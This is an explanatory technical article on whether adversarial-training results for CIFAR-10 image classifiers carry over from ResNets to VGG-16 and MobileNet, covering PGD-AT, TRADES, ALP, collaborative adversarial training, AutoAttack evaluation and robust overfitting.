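# Do adversarial training results on one network architecture hold on others?

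## Adversarial training, three kinds of network, and what it means for a result to hold

Adversarial training is a way of training image classifiers to give the right answer even when someone has slightly altered an image to mislead them. An image classifier is a neural network that takes in an image's pixel values and outputs a label such as "cat" or "truck". After ordinary training, such a network can be very accurate and still fail on adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the network misclassifies them. The change is often too small for a person to see. In adversarial training, the training program generates these examples and fits the network to their correct labels.

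Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and most of it uses one family of architectures, residual networks (ResNets). An architecture, which papers also call a "backbone", is the layout of a network (its layers, their widths and the connections between them), as distinct from the weights, which are set by training. Researchers have often stated what they found on ResNets as if it held for any network. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment, and the answer depends on which part of the finding is being tested.

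### The attacker and the training objective

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a proposed defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. In the usual CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker wants any wrong label, knows the network and all its weights (white-box access), and may change each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the usual budget is 8, written 8/255 because the networks take values scaled to between 0 and 1. This is an ℓ∞ limit, meaning that only the largest single change counts. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect such a limit, but they defend it because it is exact and because a network that fails under it will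 almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, known as PGD-AT. They wrote it as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

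Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image from the data 𝒟, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the image. The loss L grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low even after that change.

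Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so attacks approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value would raise the loss, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

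Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move with a smaller step α, computes the gradient afresh each time, and pulls any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget back to the limit (the operation Π):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

A number after the name gives the number of steps, so PGD-20 takes twenty. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget of 8 and took seven steps of size 2. They then updated the weights with the gradient of the loss on the altered images alone. The seven steps make each update take several times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training with a single-step attack takes much less computation but risks catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to PGD.

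The support for this procedure is largely empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together, which suggests that gradient-based attacks would rarely find inputs with much higher loss. For the outer problem, they relied on Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for improving the weights. The theorem requires a smooth function, but common network components such as ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values) are not smooth. PGD also finds only approximate maxima. Training still reduced the adversarial loss on small convolutional networks for handwritten digits and on ResNets for CIFAR-10, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will do so on other architectures.

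TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the objective in two. In the notation of *CAT* (2023), slightly simplified, it is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities for the clean image x differ from those for its attacked version x′. A larger λ puts more weight on making the two predictions agree and less on classifying clean images correctly. PGD-AT and TRADES are still the usual baselines. For example, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which studies robust networks as teachers for other networks, uses only teachers that are more robust than the student could become through PGD-AT or TRADES.

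### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) reports both for two copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The copy with ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 94.75% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% under PGD-20. The adversarially trained copy had a clean accuracy of 76.54% and a robust accuracy of 44.46%. Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by 18 points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the test images under attack.

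Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack used to measure it, so the attack needs to be named. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under PGD-20. Since every attack only approximates the worst case, each figure is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy. A defence can also distort the gradients so that an attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist, which is called gradient masking.

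AutoAttack (AA), which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, became the standard test partly for that reason. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if the network labels it correctly under all four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one using the usual cross-entropy loss and the other a loss based on the gaps between the network's output scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), Pang, Yang and colleagues measured the same ResNet-18's robust accuracy as 53.58% under PGD-10 and 48.51% under AA. The gap between the two scores can also change with the training method. A variant that cut short the PGD steps during training lowered robust accuracy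 by 0.9 points under PGD-10 and by 1.9 under AA.

Results also depend on which checkpoint, or saved copy of the network, a paper reports. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy during training, and the last checkpoint is the one saved at the end. Their robust accuracy can differ by several percentage points because of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on the test set late in training while still rising on the training set. A method's "gain" here means its robust accuracy minus that of a named baseline on the same architecture, in percentage points. A method that only prevents the late fall will show a gain at the last checkpoint but none at the best.

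### VGG, ResNet and MobileNet

Papers that test networks other than ResNets often use VGG and MobileNet. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023), for instance, reports results on VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and two residual networks. All of these are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters, usually 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. Each filter produces a map of values called a channel, which the next layer takes as input. Most current versions of these networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by its mean and variance over the current batch of images.

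VGG is the simplest of the three networks. It is a stack of 3 by 3 convolutions, with pooling at intervals to shrink the image, and each layer receives only the previous layer's output. The CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16 in *Towards Generalized Entropic Sparsification for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) has thirteen convolutional layers, growing from 64 channels to 512, and one classifying layer. It has 14,728,266 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about four fifths of them in five layers of 2,359,808 each. Other versions of VGG-16 are much larger. The original, built for the larger photographs of ImageNet, has 138 million parameters, and some CIFAR-10 implementations keep its large final layers and have about 134 million.

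ResNet adds skip connections. A block passes its input x through two convolutional layers to compute F(x), then outputs x + F(x), so the input also bypasses the layers. *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (2023) uses a CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 with 11,173,962 parameters, compared with 11,689,512 in the original. PreAct ResNet-18 places batch normalisation and the activation function before each convolution instead of after it, and has almost the same number of parameters. WideResNet has more channels per layer. WRN-34-10, for example, is 34 layers deep and ten times as wide as the basic design. Pang and colleagues list it at 193.20 million parameters, but their figures look like file sizes in megabytes, since they also list ResNet-18 at 44.70 million, four times its real count. At four bytes per parameter, WRN-34-10 would have about 48 million.

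MobileNet was designed for phones and other small devices, and it stays small by using depthwise separable convolutions. An ordinary 3 by 3 layer with 512 channels in and 512 out needs 3 × 3 × 512 × 512 weights, about 2.36 million, which is the size of VGG-16's largest layers. MobileNet replaces it with a depthwise convolution, which applies one 3 by 3 filter to each channel separately (4,608 weights), followed by a pointwise convolution, which mixes the channels at each pixel (262,144 weights). Together they use about a ninth as many weights as the ordinary layer. On ImageNet, *MobileNets* (2017) reports 70.6% accuracy with 4.2 million parameters, against 71.5% for VGG-16. The CIFAR-10 version of MobileNet V1 in *DualConv* (2022) has 3.22 million parameters, and one early layer is altered so that it does not shrink the already small images.

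MobileNetV2 keeps MobileNet V1's depthwise convolutions and rearranges them into inverted residual blocks. Each block widens a narrow set of channels, filters them depthwise, and narrows them again without an activation function at the end. Skip connections join the narrow ends. ResNet also has skip connections, but VGG and MobileNet V1 do not.

MobileNetV2 is also small only in its number of parameters. In *Locally Free Weight Sharing for Network Width Search* (2021), MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 had 2.2 million parameters against 20 million for a VGG network, but it needed about three quarters as many operations (297 million against 399 million). Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 94.81% against 93.99%. If VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 give different results under adversarial training, the difference could come from size, skip connections or the type of convolution, and we can't tell which from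 this comparison alone.

### What may carry over to another architecture

The question here is whether a training method that works on one architecture still works when used to train another. Transferable adversarial examples are a separate subject. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), for example, adversarially trained 36 architectures and tested whether images altered to fool some of the networks also fooled others.

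When the architecture changes, five things may or may not stay the same: the level of robust accuracy, the direction of a method's gain, the size of the gain, the ranking of methods, and the settings that work best. The invented figures below show how some can stay the same while others change. They give robust accuracy under AA in per cent, with the gain over PGD-AT in brackets.

| Training method | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2, settings from ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2, settings chosen afresh |
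|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT (baseline) | 48.0 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Method A | 50.0 (+2.0) | 44.5 (+2.5) | 45.0 (+2.0) |
| Method B | 51.0 (+3.0) | 43.0 (+1.0) | 46.0 (+3.0) |

With the ResNet-18 settings, both methods still beat the baseline on MobileNetV2, so the direction of the gain holds. The ranking doesn't hold, because A leads on MobileNetV2 while B leads on ResNet-18. B's gain is also only a third of what it was on ResNet-18. A paper that tested only B could truthfully report an improvement on both architectures, but an engineer who chose B for a phone based on the ResNet-18 column would have picked the worse method.

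The baseline's fall from 48 to 42 counts against neither method, because levels differ between architectures. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports robust accuracies of 50.15% for VGG-19, 52.38% for ResNet-18 and 54.86% for DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the outputs of many earlier ones. All three were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 against an attack with an ℓ2 limit, which bounds the overall size of the change instead of the largest pixel change. The settings came from common practice and were not tuned for each network, so the figures may understate what some of the architectures can do. Levels also vary within an architecture. The ResNet-18 in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* had 44.46% robust accuracy under PGD-20, and the one Pang and colleagues trained had 53.58% under PGD-10. The slightly different attack is unlikely to explain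 that nine-point gap by itself. One therefore learns very little about architecture by comparing a VGG figure from one paper with a ResNet figure from another.

The middle column is a fixed-setting replication, which repeats an experiment on a new architecture with the original training settings. The last column is a retuned replication, in which the experimenter chooses new settings for the new architecture. The original ranking returns in the last column, which would mean that the settings caused the reversal. The experimenter has to retune the baseline as well as the method. If only B were retuned, its 46.0 would be compared with the untuned baseline's 42.0, and its gain would appear to be four points when a fair comparison gives three.

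### Four ways architecture could change a result

At least four hypotheses could explain why a finding from ResNets might change on another architecture, and more than one may apply in the same experiment.

Early evidence suggests that a network's capacity, roughly the range of functions it can represent, affects how well adversarial training works. To classify robustly, a network must give the same label to a whole box of possible images around each training image, which requires a more complicated boundary between the classes. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network for handwritten digits and kept doubling its width. The smallest versions could learn the task from ordinary images, but under PGD training they predicted a single class for every image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, concluded more generally that larger models benefit more from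 PGD-AT. However, the experiments varied width within a given design, so applying them to MobileNetV2, which has few parameters and a different design, requires a further assumption. Low capacity could also increase or decrease a method's gain, since a small network may have more room to improve or may be unable to meet an added demand.

The placement of normalisation layers could matter because clean and attacked images produce different statistics inside a network. During training, the program can compute the attack with either the current batch's statistics or stored averages. If it uses the batch's statistics, every PGD step also updates the stored averages. How much this disturbs the network may depend on whether the normalisation layers come after each convolution, as in MobileNet V1, or before it, as in a PreAct ResNet. For this reason, Pang and colleagues compared the two ways of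 computing the attack on several architectures.

Gradients also take different paths through these networks. In VGG, a gradient must pass back through every layer to reach the image, whereas skip connections give it shorter routes. Adversarial training uses gradients both to create the attack and to update the weights, so a different path may change both how hard the training examples are and how well the network learns from them. Researchers then test the result with PGD, which also uses gradients. If the gradients are less informative on one architecture, PGD will find fewer adversarial examples there and the network will look more robust than it is. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, offers a partial check.

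Finally, the best settings may differ between architectures. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training, is a likely example. *MobileNets* advises little or none of it on the depthwise filters, which have very few weights, and Pang and colleagues found that robust accuracy on a WideResNet was highly sensitive to its value. A value chosen on ResNet-18 could hurt one method more than another on MobileNet, as it does method B in the invented table, even if both methods work on MobileNet.

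## One method on ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNet: collaborative adversarial training

Collaborative adversarial training (CAT) trains two networks at once, and each learns partly from the other's predictions. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *CAT*. They developed it on ResNet-18 and then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment on VGG-16 and MobileNet with the same three baselines and training settings.

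Two of the baselines are PGD-AT and TRADES. The third is adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced. Logits are the scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. ALP adds a penalty to adversarial training for any difference between the logits of a clean image x and those of its attacked version x′:

$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(z_\theta(x_i),\, z_\theta(x_i')\big)$$

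J is the adversarial training loss, z represents the logits, m is the number of images in the batch, and D is an ℓ2 loss that measures the distance between the two sets of logits. TRADES is similar but compares probabilities instead of logits.

ALP's early results did not hold up well. Kannan and colleagues reported that it raised accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attack from 3.9% to 27.9%. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) then reduced an ALP network's accuracy to 0.6% with an attack that aims for a particular wrong label. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found that ALP may give some real robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than its inventors had claimed. They also found that results under PGD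 depended heavily on the attack's settings, so AutoAttack is a useful check on ALP's PGD scores.

### How the two networks learn from each other

The idea for CAT came from comparing ResNet-18 networks trained with different methods. Their robust accuracy was similar, but they made mistakes on different images. *CAT* measures this as "prediction discrepancy", the share of test images to which two networks give different labels. It was 18.98% for PGD-AT and ALP, 21.05% for TRADES and ALP, and 22.54% for PGD-AT and TRADES. The researchers reasoned that each network in a pair had learned something the other had not.

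Suppose that network f uses PGD-AT and network g uses TRADES. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the two networks separately. This produces one set of adversarial examples made against f, written x′_f, and another made against g, written x′_g. The program then runs both sets through both networks and computes a loss for each network:

$$L_f = \alpha\,L_{\text{PGD-AT}} + (1-\alpha)\,D_{KL}\big(f(x'_f),\,\hat g(x'_f)\big)$$

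$$L_g = \alpha\,L_{\text{TRADES}} + (1-\alpha)\,D_{KL}\big(g(x'_g),\,\hat f(x'_g)\big)$$

The first term in each line is the network's usual training loss, which depends on the correct labels. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions on its own adversarial examples and its partner's predictions on the same images. The hat means the program treats the partner's predictions as fixed, so the loss for f changes only the weights of f. After training, each network classifies images alone, so CAT needs more computation than a single network only during training.

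A partner can be a useful teacher because an image altered to fool one network is less likely to fool another. Liu, Lau and colleagues (2021) measured this for a closely related method in *Mutual Adversarial Training*. Under PGD-100, their two ResNet-18 networks correctly classified 57.16% and 56.35% of images altered to fool the network itself, but 63.49% and 63.92% of those altered to fool its partner. The partner's predictions also carry more information than a label does. If the partner gives a picture a 60% probability of being a cat and 30% of being a dog, the network learns that the picture also resembles a dog. In CAT, the partner predicts from the attacked image. In the 2021 method, it predicts from the clean image, because the researchers worried that an adversarial example could mislead it as well.

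The weight α sets how much a network learns from the correct labels relative to its partner's predictions. The CAT researchers tried values from 1/50 to 1/5 on ResNet-18, with PGD-AT and TRADES as the two methods, and chose 1/20, mainly for its robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The partner's predictions then have 95% of the weight, although their influence may be smaller because the divergence shrinks as the networks come to agree. Without any weight on the labels, training collapses, since the two networks could agree perfectly by giving every image the same prediction.

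The researchers also used ResNet-18 to choose which two methods to combine. Under AutoAttack, the better network of each pair had a robust accuracy of 49.96% with PGD-AT and ALP, 50.86% with PGD-AT and TRADES, and 51.02% with TRADES and ALP. The researchers used TRADES and ALP from then on, and "CAT" below means that version.

### The gain under AutoAttack depends on the baseline

The researchers trained VGG-16 and MobileNet with the same settings they had used for ResNet-18, including α. Training ran for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) on ten-step PGD examples, with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The researchers cite the original 2017 design for MobileNet, so the network is presumably MobileNet V1. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint, in per cent.

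| Training method | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 47.55 | 43.69 | 40.10 |
| TRADES | 49.21 | 44.63 | 41.08 |
| ALP | 48.48 | 43.68 | 40.01 |
| CAT, network 1 | 51.02 | 45.48 | 42.20 |
| CAT, network 2 | 50.85 | 45.33 | 42.16 |

Both CAT networks beat all three baselines on every architecture, but the size of the gain varied. TRADES was the strongest baseline throughout, and CAT's lead over it was about half as large on VGG-16 as on ResNet-18. The next table gives network 1's gains in percentage points, alongside the improvements *CAT* reports in its text.

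| Gain of CAT | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| over PGD-AT | 3.47 | 1.79 | 2.10 |
| over ALP | 2.54 | 1.80 | 2.19 |
| over TRADES | 1.81 | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| as stated in the text | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The gains stated in the text seem to use different baselines. The 2.0 stated for VGG-16 is close to the gain over PGD-AT or ALP and more than twice the gain over TRADES, while the 1.0 stated for MobileNet is close to the gain over TRADES. MobileNet benefited slightly more than VGG-16 whichever baseline is used for both, although VGG-16 appears to have benefited twice as much if one reads only the text.

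TRADES is the more useful baseline for anyone deciding whether to adopt CAT, because they could use TRADES instead. On VGG-16, switching from PGD-AT to TRADES gives 0.94 of the 1.79 points. The choice of baseline also matters in the results of Liu, Lau and colleagues, where it changes which architecture benefits more. They tested their method on ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10. Under PGD-100, its gain over PGD-AT was larger on WRN-34-10 (8.30 points against 7.65), but its gain over the strongest baseline, MART, which puts more weight on misclassified images, was larger on ResNet-18 (3.70 against 2.53).

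*CAT* gives one figure per network, without the spread over repeated runs. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.16 points under AutoAttack over four runs of another method on ResNet-18. If the CAT results varied by a similar amount, chance would be unlikely to explain even the 0.85-point gain on VGG-16, or the drop in the gain from 1.81 to 0.85 points. The gains over TRADES on VGG-16 and MobileNet differ by only 0.27 points, which could easily be chance.

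The gain was also smaller on WRN-34-10, which has skip connections, so there is little reason to attribute the smaller gains on VGG-16 and MobileNet V1 to their lack of them. On WRN-34-10, the better CAT network had a robust accuracy of 54.20%, against 53.08% for TRADES, a gain of 1.12 points. This comparison is less direct than the others because the TRADES figure is a previously published one. The number of parameters does not explain the pattern either, since MobileNet is the smallest of these networks and WRN-34-10 by far the largest, and their gains were the same.

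CAT improved clean accuracy as well as robust accuracy. Its two networks beat TRADES on clean accuracy by 0.74 and 1.58 points on ResNet-18, 0.12 and 1.01 on VGG-16, and 4.30 and 4.02 on MobileNet. For someone training a MobileNet, the much larger gain in clean accuracy may matter more than the extra point of robust accuracy.

### The baselines change order under PGD-20

The same networks rank differently under PGD-20. The table again gives robust accuracy in per cent at the best checkpoint.

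| Training method | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 51.76 | 48.39 | 44.99 |
| TRADES | 52.63 | 48.28 | 45.26 |
| ALP | 51.88 | 47.30 | 43.95 |
| CAT, network 1 | 54.44 | 49.43 | 46.38 |
| CAT, network 2 | 54.17 | 48.30 | 46.22 |

ALP leads PGD-AT by only 0.12 points on ResNet-18, which is too small to mean much, but comes last on VGG-16 and MobileNet, where it trails PGD-AT by 1.09 and 1.04 points. Under AutoAttack, ALP leads PGD-AT by 0.93 points on ResNet-18 and ties with it on the other two. ALP loses about a point relative to PGD-AT in both comparisons when the architecture changes, which makes it more likely that the drop is real and not a product of one attack.

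The cause may be that ALP, with the same settings, favoured clean accuracy over robust accuracy more strongly on VGG-16 and MobileNet than on ResNet-18. Its advantage over PGD-AT on unaltered images was 1.03 points on ResNet-18, 1.92 on VGG-16 and 3.22 on MobileNet. A different penalty weight λ might have corrected this. Kannan and colleagues chose a λ of 1 for a small network on handwritten digits and 0.5 for a different network on photographs of house numbers, where values above 2 gave no benefit.

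The ranking of TRADES and PGD-AT also varies by network, but how it varies depends on the attack. Under PGD-20, TRADES leads on ResNet-18 and MobileNet and is effectively tied on VGG-16, where it trails by 0.11 points. The CW attack used here takes 20 steps and has a loss based on the gaps between output scores. Under CW, TRADES leads by 0.74 points on ResNet-18 but trails PGD-AT by 0.39 on VGG-16 and 0.99 on MobileNet. Under AutoAttack, TRADES leads by at least 0.94 points on all three. AutoAttack's ranking is the better guide because it finds more adversarial examples than either of the other attacks. Testing only with CW would have shown a reversal between networks that AutoAttack does not support.

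CAT's gain looks less reliable on VGG-16 under PGD-20. Network 1 beats PGD-AT, the best baseline, by 1.04 points, but network 2 shows no gain, at 48.30% against PGD-AT's 48.39%. The 0.09-point difference is not evidence that CAT does harm. Network 2 is probably the one that used ALP, judging by the order in which the paper names the methods. If so, CAT raised its robust accuracy by a full point over ALP alone, but only to about the level of PGD-AT.

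This also casts doubt on the choice of methods to combine. On ResNet-18, ALP was the second-best baseline under AutoAttack, and combining TRADES with ALP beat combining TRADES with PGD-AT by only 0.16 points. On VGG-16 and MobileNet, ALP had no advantage over PGD-AT under AutoAttack and was clearly worse under PGD-20. TRADES and PGD-AT might therefore be the better pair for either architecture, but the researchers compared pairs only on ResNet-18.

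### How far the experiment can measure the gain

Using settings from ResNet-18 could bias the comparison in two ways. The weight α and the pair of methods may not suit VGG-16 or MobileNet, so CAT could do better there than the tables suggest. The gain on ResNet-18 may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose α and the pair using the same results they reported. Both effects would make the gain appear to shrink on a new architecture. Liu, Lau and colleagues instead set aside 20% of the training images to choose their own weight. They gave the partner's predictions 60% of the weight on CIFAR-10 and 45% on CIFAR-100, so the best value can change with the dataset. They also used different learning rates and weight decay for ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10.

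The CAT paper chose each best checkpoint by its PGD-10 accuracy on the test set, which makes the absolute accuracies somewhat optimistic. The effect on the gains is harder to predict, because this can favour one method more than another.

Baseline results also vary between research groups. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) reports a best robust accuracy of 44.19% under AutoAttack for PGD-AT on VGG-16, half a point higher than in the CAT experiments. CAT's gain over PGD-AT would fall from 1.79 points to 1.29 against that baseline. Under PGD-20, the same baseline reached 50.56%, more than either CAT network. The difference between two groups' baselines can therefore be as large as CAT's gain. This does not show that CAT fails on VGG-16, because the two groups may have used different training settings, and better settings could help CAT too.

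CAT trains two networks where each baseline trains one, so part of the gain could come just from having a partner. The researchers tested this on ResNet-18 by running CAT with TRADES for both networks. The better network reached 50.30% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.09 points above TRADES alone. Pairing TRADES with ALP instead added another 0.72 points. On ResNet-18, more than half of the gain over TRADES therefore came from training with a partner, and the rest from using different methods. They report no such test on VGG-16 or MobileNet. On VGG-16, where the whole gain over TRADES is 0.85 points, using different methods may add very little.

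On ResNet-18, a single network trained against both PGD and CW attacks had 48.06% accuracy under AutoAttack, only half a point more than PGD-AT. Three networks trained together, one each with PGD-AT, ALP and TRADES, had between 51.28% and 51.74%. Adding networks seems to help, but training then takes more compute.

The evidence that disagreement between methods drives the improvement is weaker. Under PGD-20, pairs of methods with a larger prediction discrepancy had higher robust accuracy after collaborating (53.11%, 54.44% and 54.52%). But there are only three pairs, and the last two differ by 0.08 points and their order reverses under AutoAttack. The researchers also don't report the discrepancy between two networks trained with the same method from different random starting weights, which would show how much disagreement arises without a difference in method. CAT's smaller gain on VGG-16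 could be explained by networks disagreeing less on that architecture than on ResNet-18, but the researchers reported discrepancies only for ResNet-18.

### Reruns and later collaborative methods

Liu, Kuang and colleagues released their code and trained networks in May 2023, so others could repeat the experiments with settings chosen for each architecture. No other group appears to have published such a rerun on VGG-16 or MobileNet.

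Two later papers on networks that learn together do not settle how large CAT's gain is outside the residual family. *Adversarial Training via Adaptive Knowledge Amalgamation of an Ensemble of Teachers* (2024) reports results on ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10, both residual networks, for a version with three equal partners. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained groups of networks whose predictions are averaged, giving more weight to images on which the other members disagree. They call the method "model-agnostic", meaning that it can be added to other ways of training such groups. Their main comparison, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, does not include CAT. Gains of CAT's size still matter in this field. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026), which trains small networks with the help of robust larger ones, reports improvements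 of up to 0.72 points under AutoAttack.

The change in order between PGD-AT and ALP is easier to check than CAT's gain, because other researchers have since used PGD-AT and ALP on several architectures. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 networks with 13 methods, including PGD-AT, TRADES and ALP but not CAT. They used ten architectures, including VGG-19, ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10, and put the results on a public leaderboard. VGG-19 has the same plain design as VGG-16, so if ALP also did worse than PGD-AT on VGG-19, that would suggest the result in the CAT experiments wasn't just due to one group's settings.

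## Robust overfitting and its remedies on VGG, MobileNetV2 and ResNet

The CAT results all come from best checkpoints, before robust overfitting begins. Robust accuracy falls almost as much late in training on VGG-16 as on a ResNet, but it falls by less than one percentage point on MobileNetV2. A remedy therefore has less overfitting to correct on MobileNetV2, and how much it seems to help depends on which checkpoints a paper compares.

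### The late fall on residual networks

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named robust overfitting and measured it on four datasets. They ran PGD-AT long past its peak and tested the networks with PGD throughout. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. A WRN-28-10 reached 56.8% robust test accuracy soon after the first cut but fell to 48.6% by the end, although its robust accuracy on the training images was still rising. Clean test accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

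The table gives their robust accuracies under ℓ∞ attacks, in per cent. The last column is in percentage points.

| Dataset | Network | Best checkpoint | End of training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | PreAct ResNet-18 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

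The ImageNet experiment used a smaller budget of 4/255 and continued training a network that another group had released. The network's robust accuracy fluctuated widely in the last epochs, so the 22.8-point drop is only a rough figure. Robust accuracy also fell under ℓ2 attacks, by 1.2 points on SVHN and up to 31.8 on ImageNet, and with TRADES and single-step training.

Rice and colleagues concluded that robust overfitting is a general property of adversarial training. Their experiments support this across datasets, attack limits and training methods, but not across architectures, because every network they tested belongs to the residual family.

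### Early stopping and the choice of checkpoint

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the best checkpoint from the training run. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to choose this checkpoint without using the test set. On a PreAct ResNet-18, the checkpoint they chose had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the one that was best on the test set.

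Rice and colleagues argued that early stopping alone could match nearly all the improvements that researchers had claimed over PGD-AT. The TRADES paper's robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, apparently a large improvement on PGD-AT, came from a checkpoint shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped by about six points. When they also took the best checkpoint of PGD-AT, with the same architecture and the same PGD-20 attack, it reached 57.7%.

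That conclusion is based on PGD attacks. Under AutoAttack, TRADES keeps a small lead even with early stopping. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, TRADES beat PGD-AT at the best checkpoint by 0.58 points on PreAct ResNet-18 and 0.82 on WRN-34-10. At the last checkpoint, it was 4.09 points ahead on PreAct ResNet-18 and 0.25 behind on WRN-34-10. Comparing only the last checkpoints would therefore suggest a large gain that disappears on the bigger network, while the best checkpoints show a small gain on both.

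Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for ordinary overfitting on PreAct ResNet-18. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, gave a robust accuracy of 51.2% at the end of training. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 50.9%. Neither matched early stopping. Only adding training images labelled by another classifier clearly improved on early stopping alone, and only when the two were combined, which gave 59.8%.

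### VGG-16 falls and MobileNetV2 barely does

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* reports results at both checkpoints for two networks that are neither ResNets nor WideResNets. The researchers chose the best checkpoint using 1,000 held-out images. The table shows robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack after PGD-AT on CIFAR-10.

| Architecture | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
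| PreAct ResNet-18 | 47.51 | 42.31 | 5.20 |
| WRN-34-10 | 51.94 | 45.87 | 6.07 |
| VGG-16 | 44.19 | 39.66 | 4.53 |
| MobileNetV2 | 46.01 | 45.27 | 0.74 |

Robust overfitting is not peculiar to residual networks, since VGG-16 loses nearly as much robust accuracy as PreAct ResNet-18. Skip connections do not explain the pattern either, because VGG-16 has none and loses a lot, while MobileNetV2 has them and loses little. The same contrast appears under PGD-20, where robust accuracy falls by 6.31 points on VGG-16 and 0.89 on MobileNetV2. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, but the difference of 3.8 points under AutoAttack is far larger than the variation between runs that other studies report.

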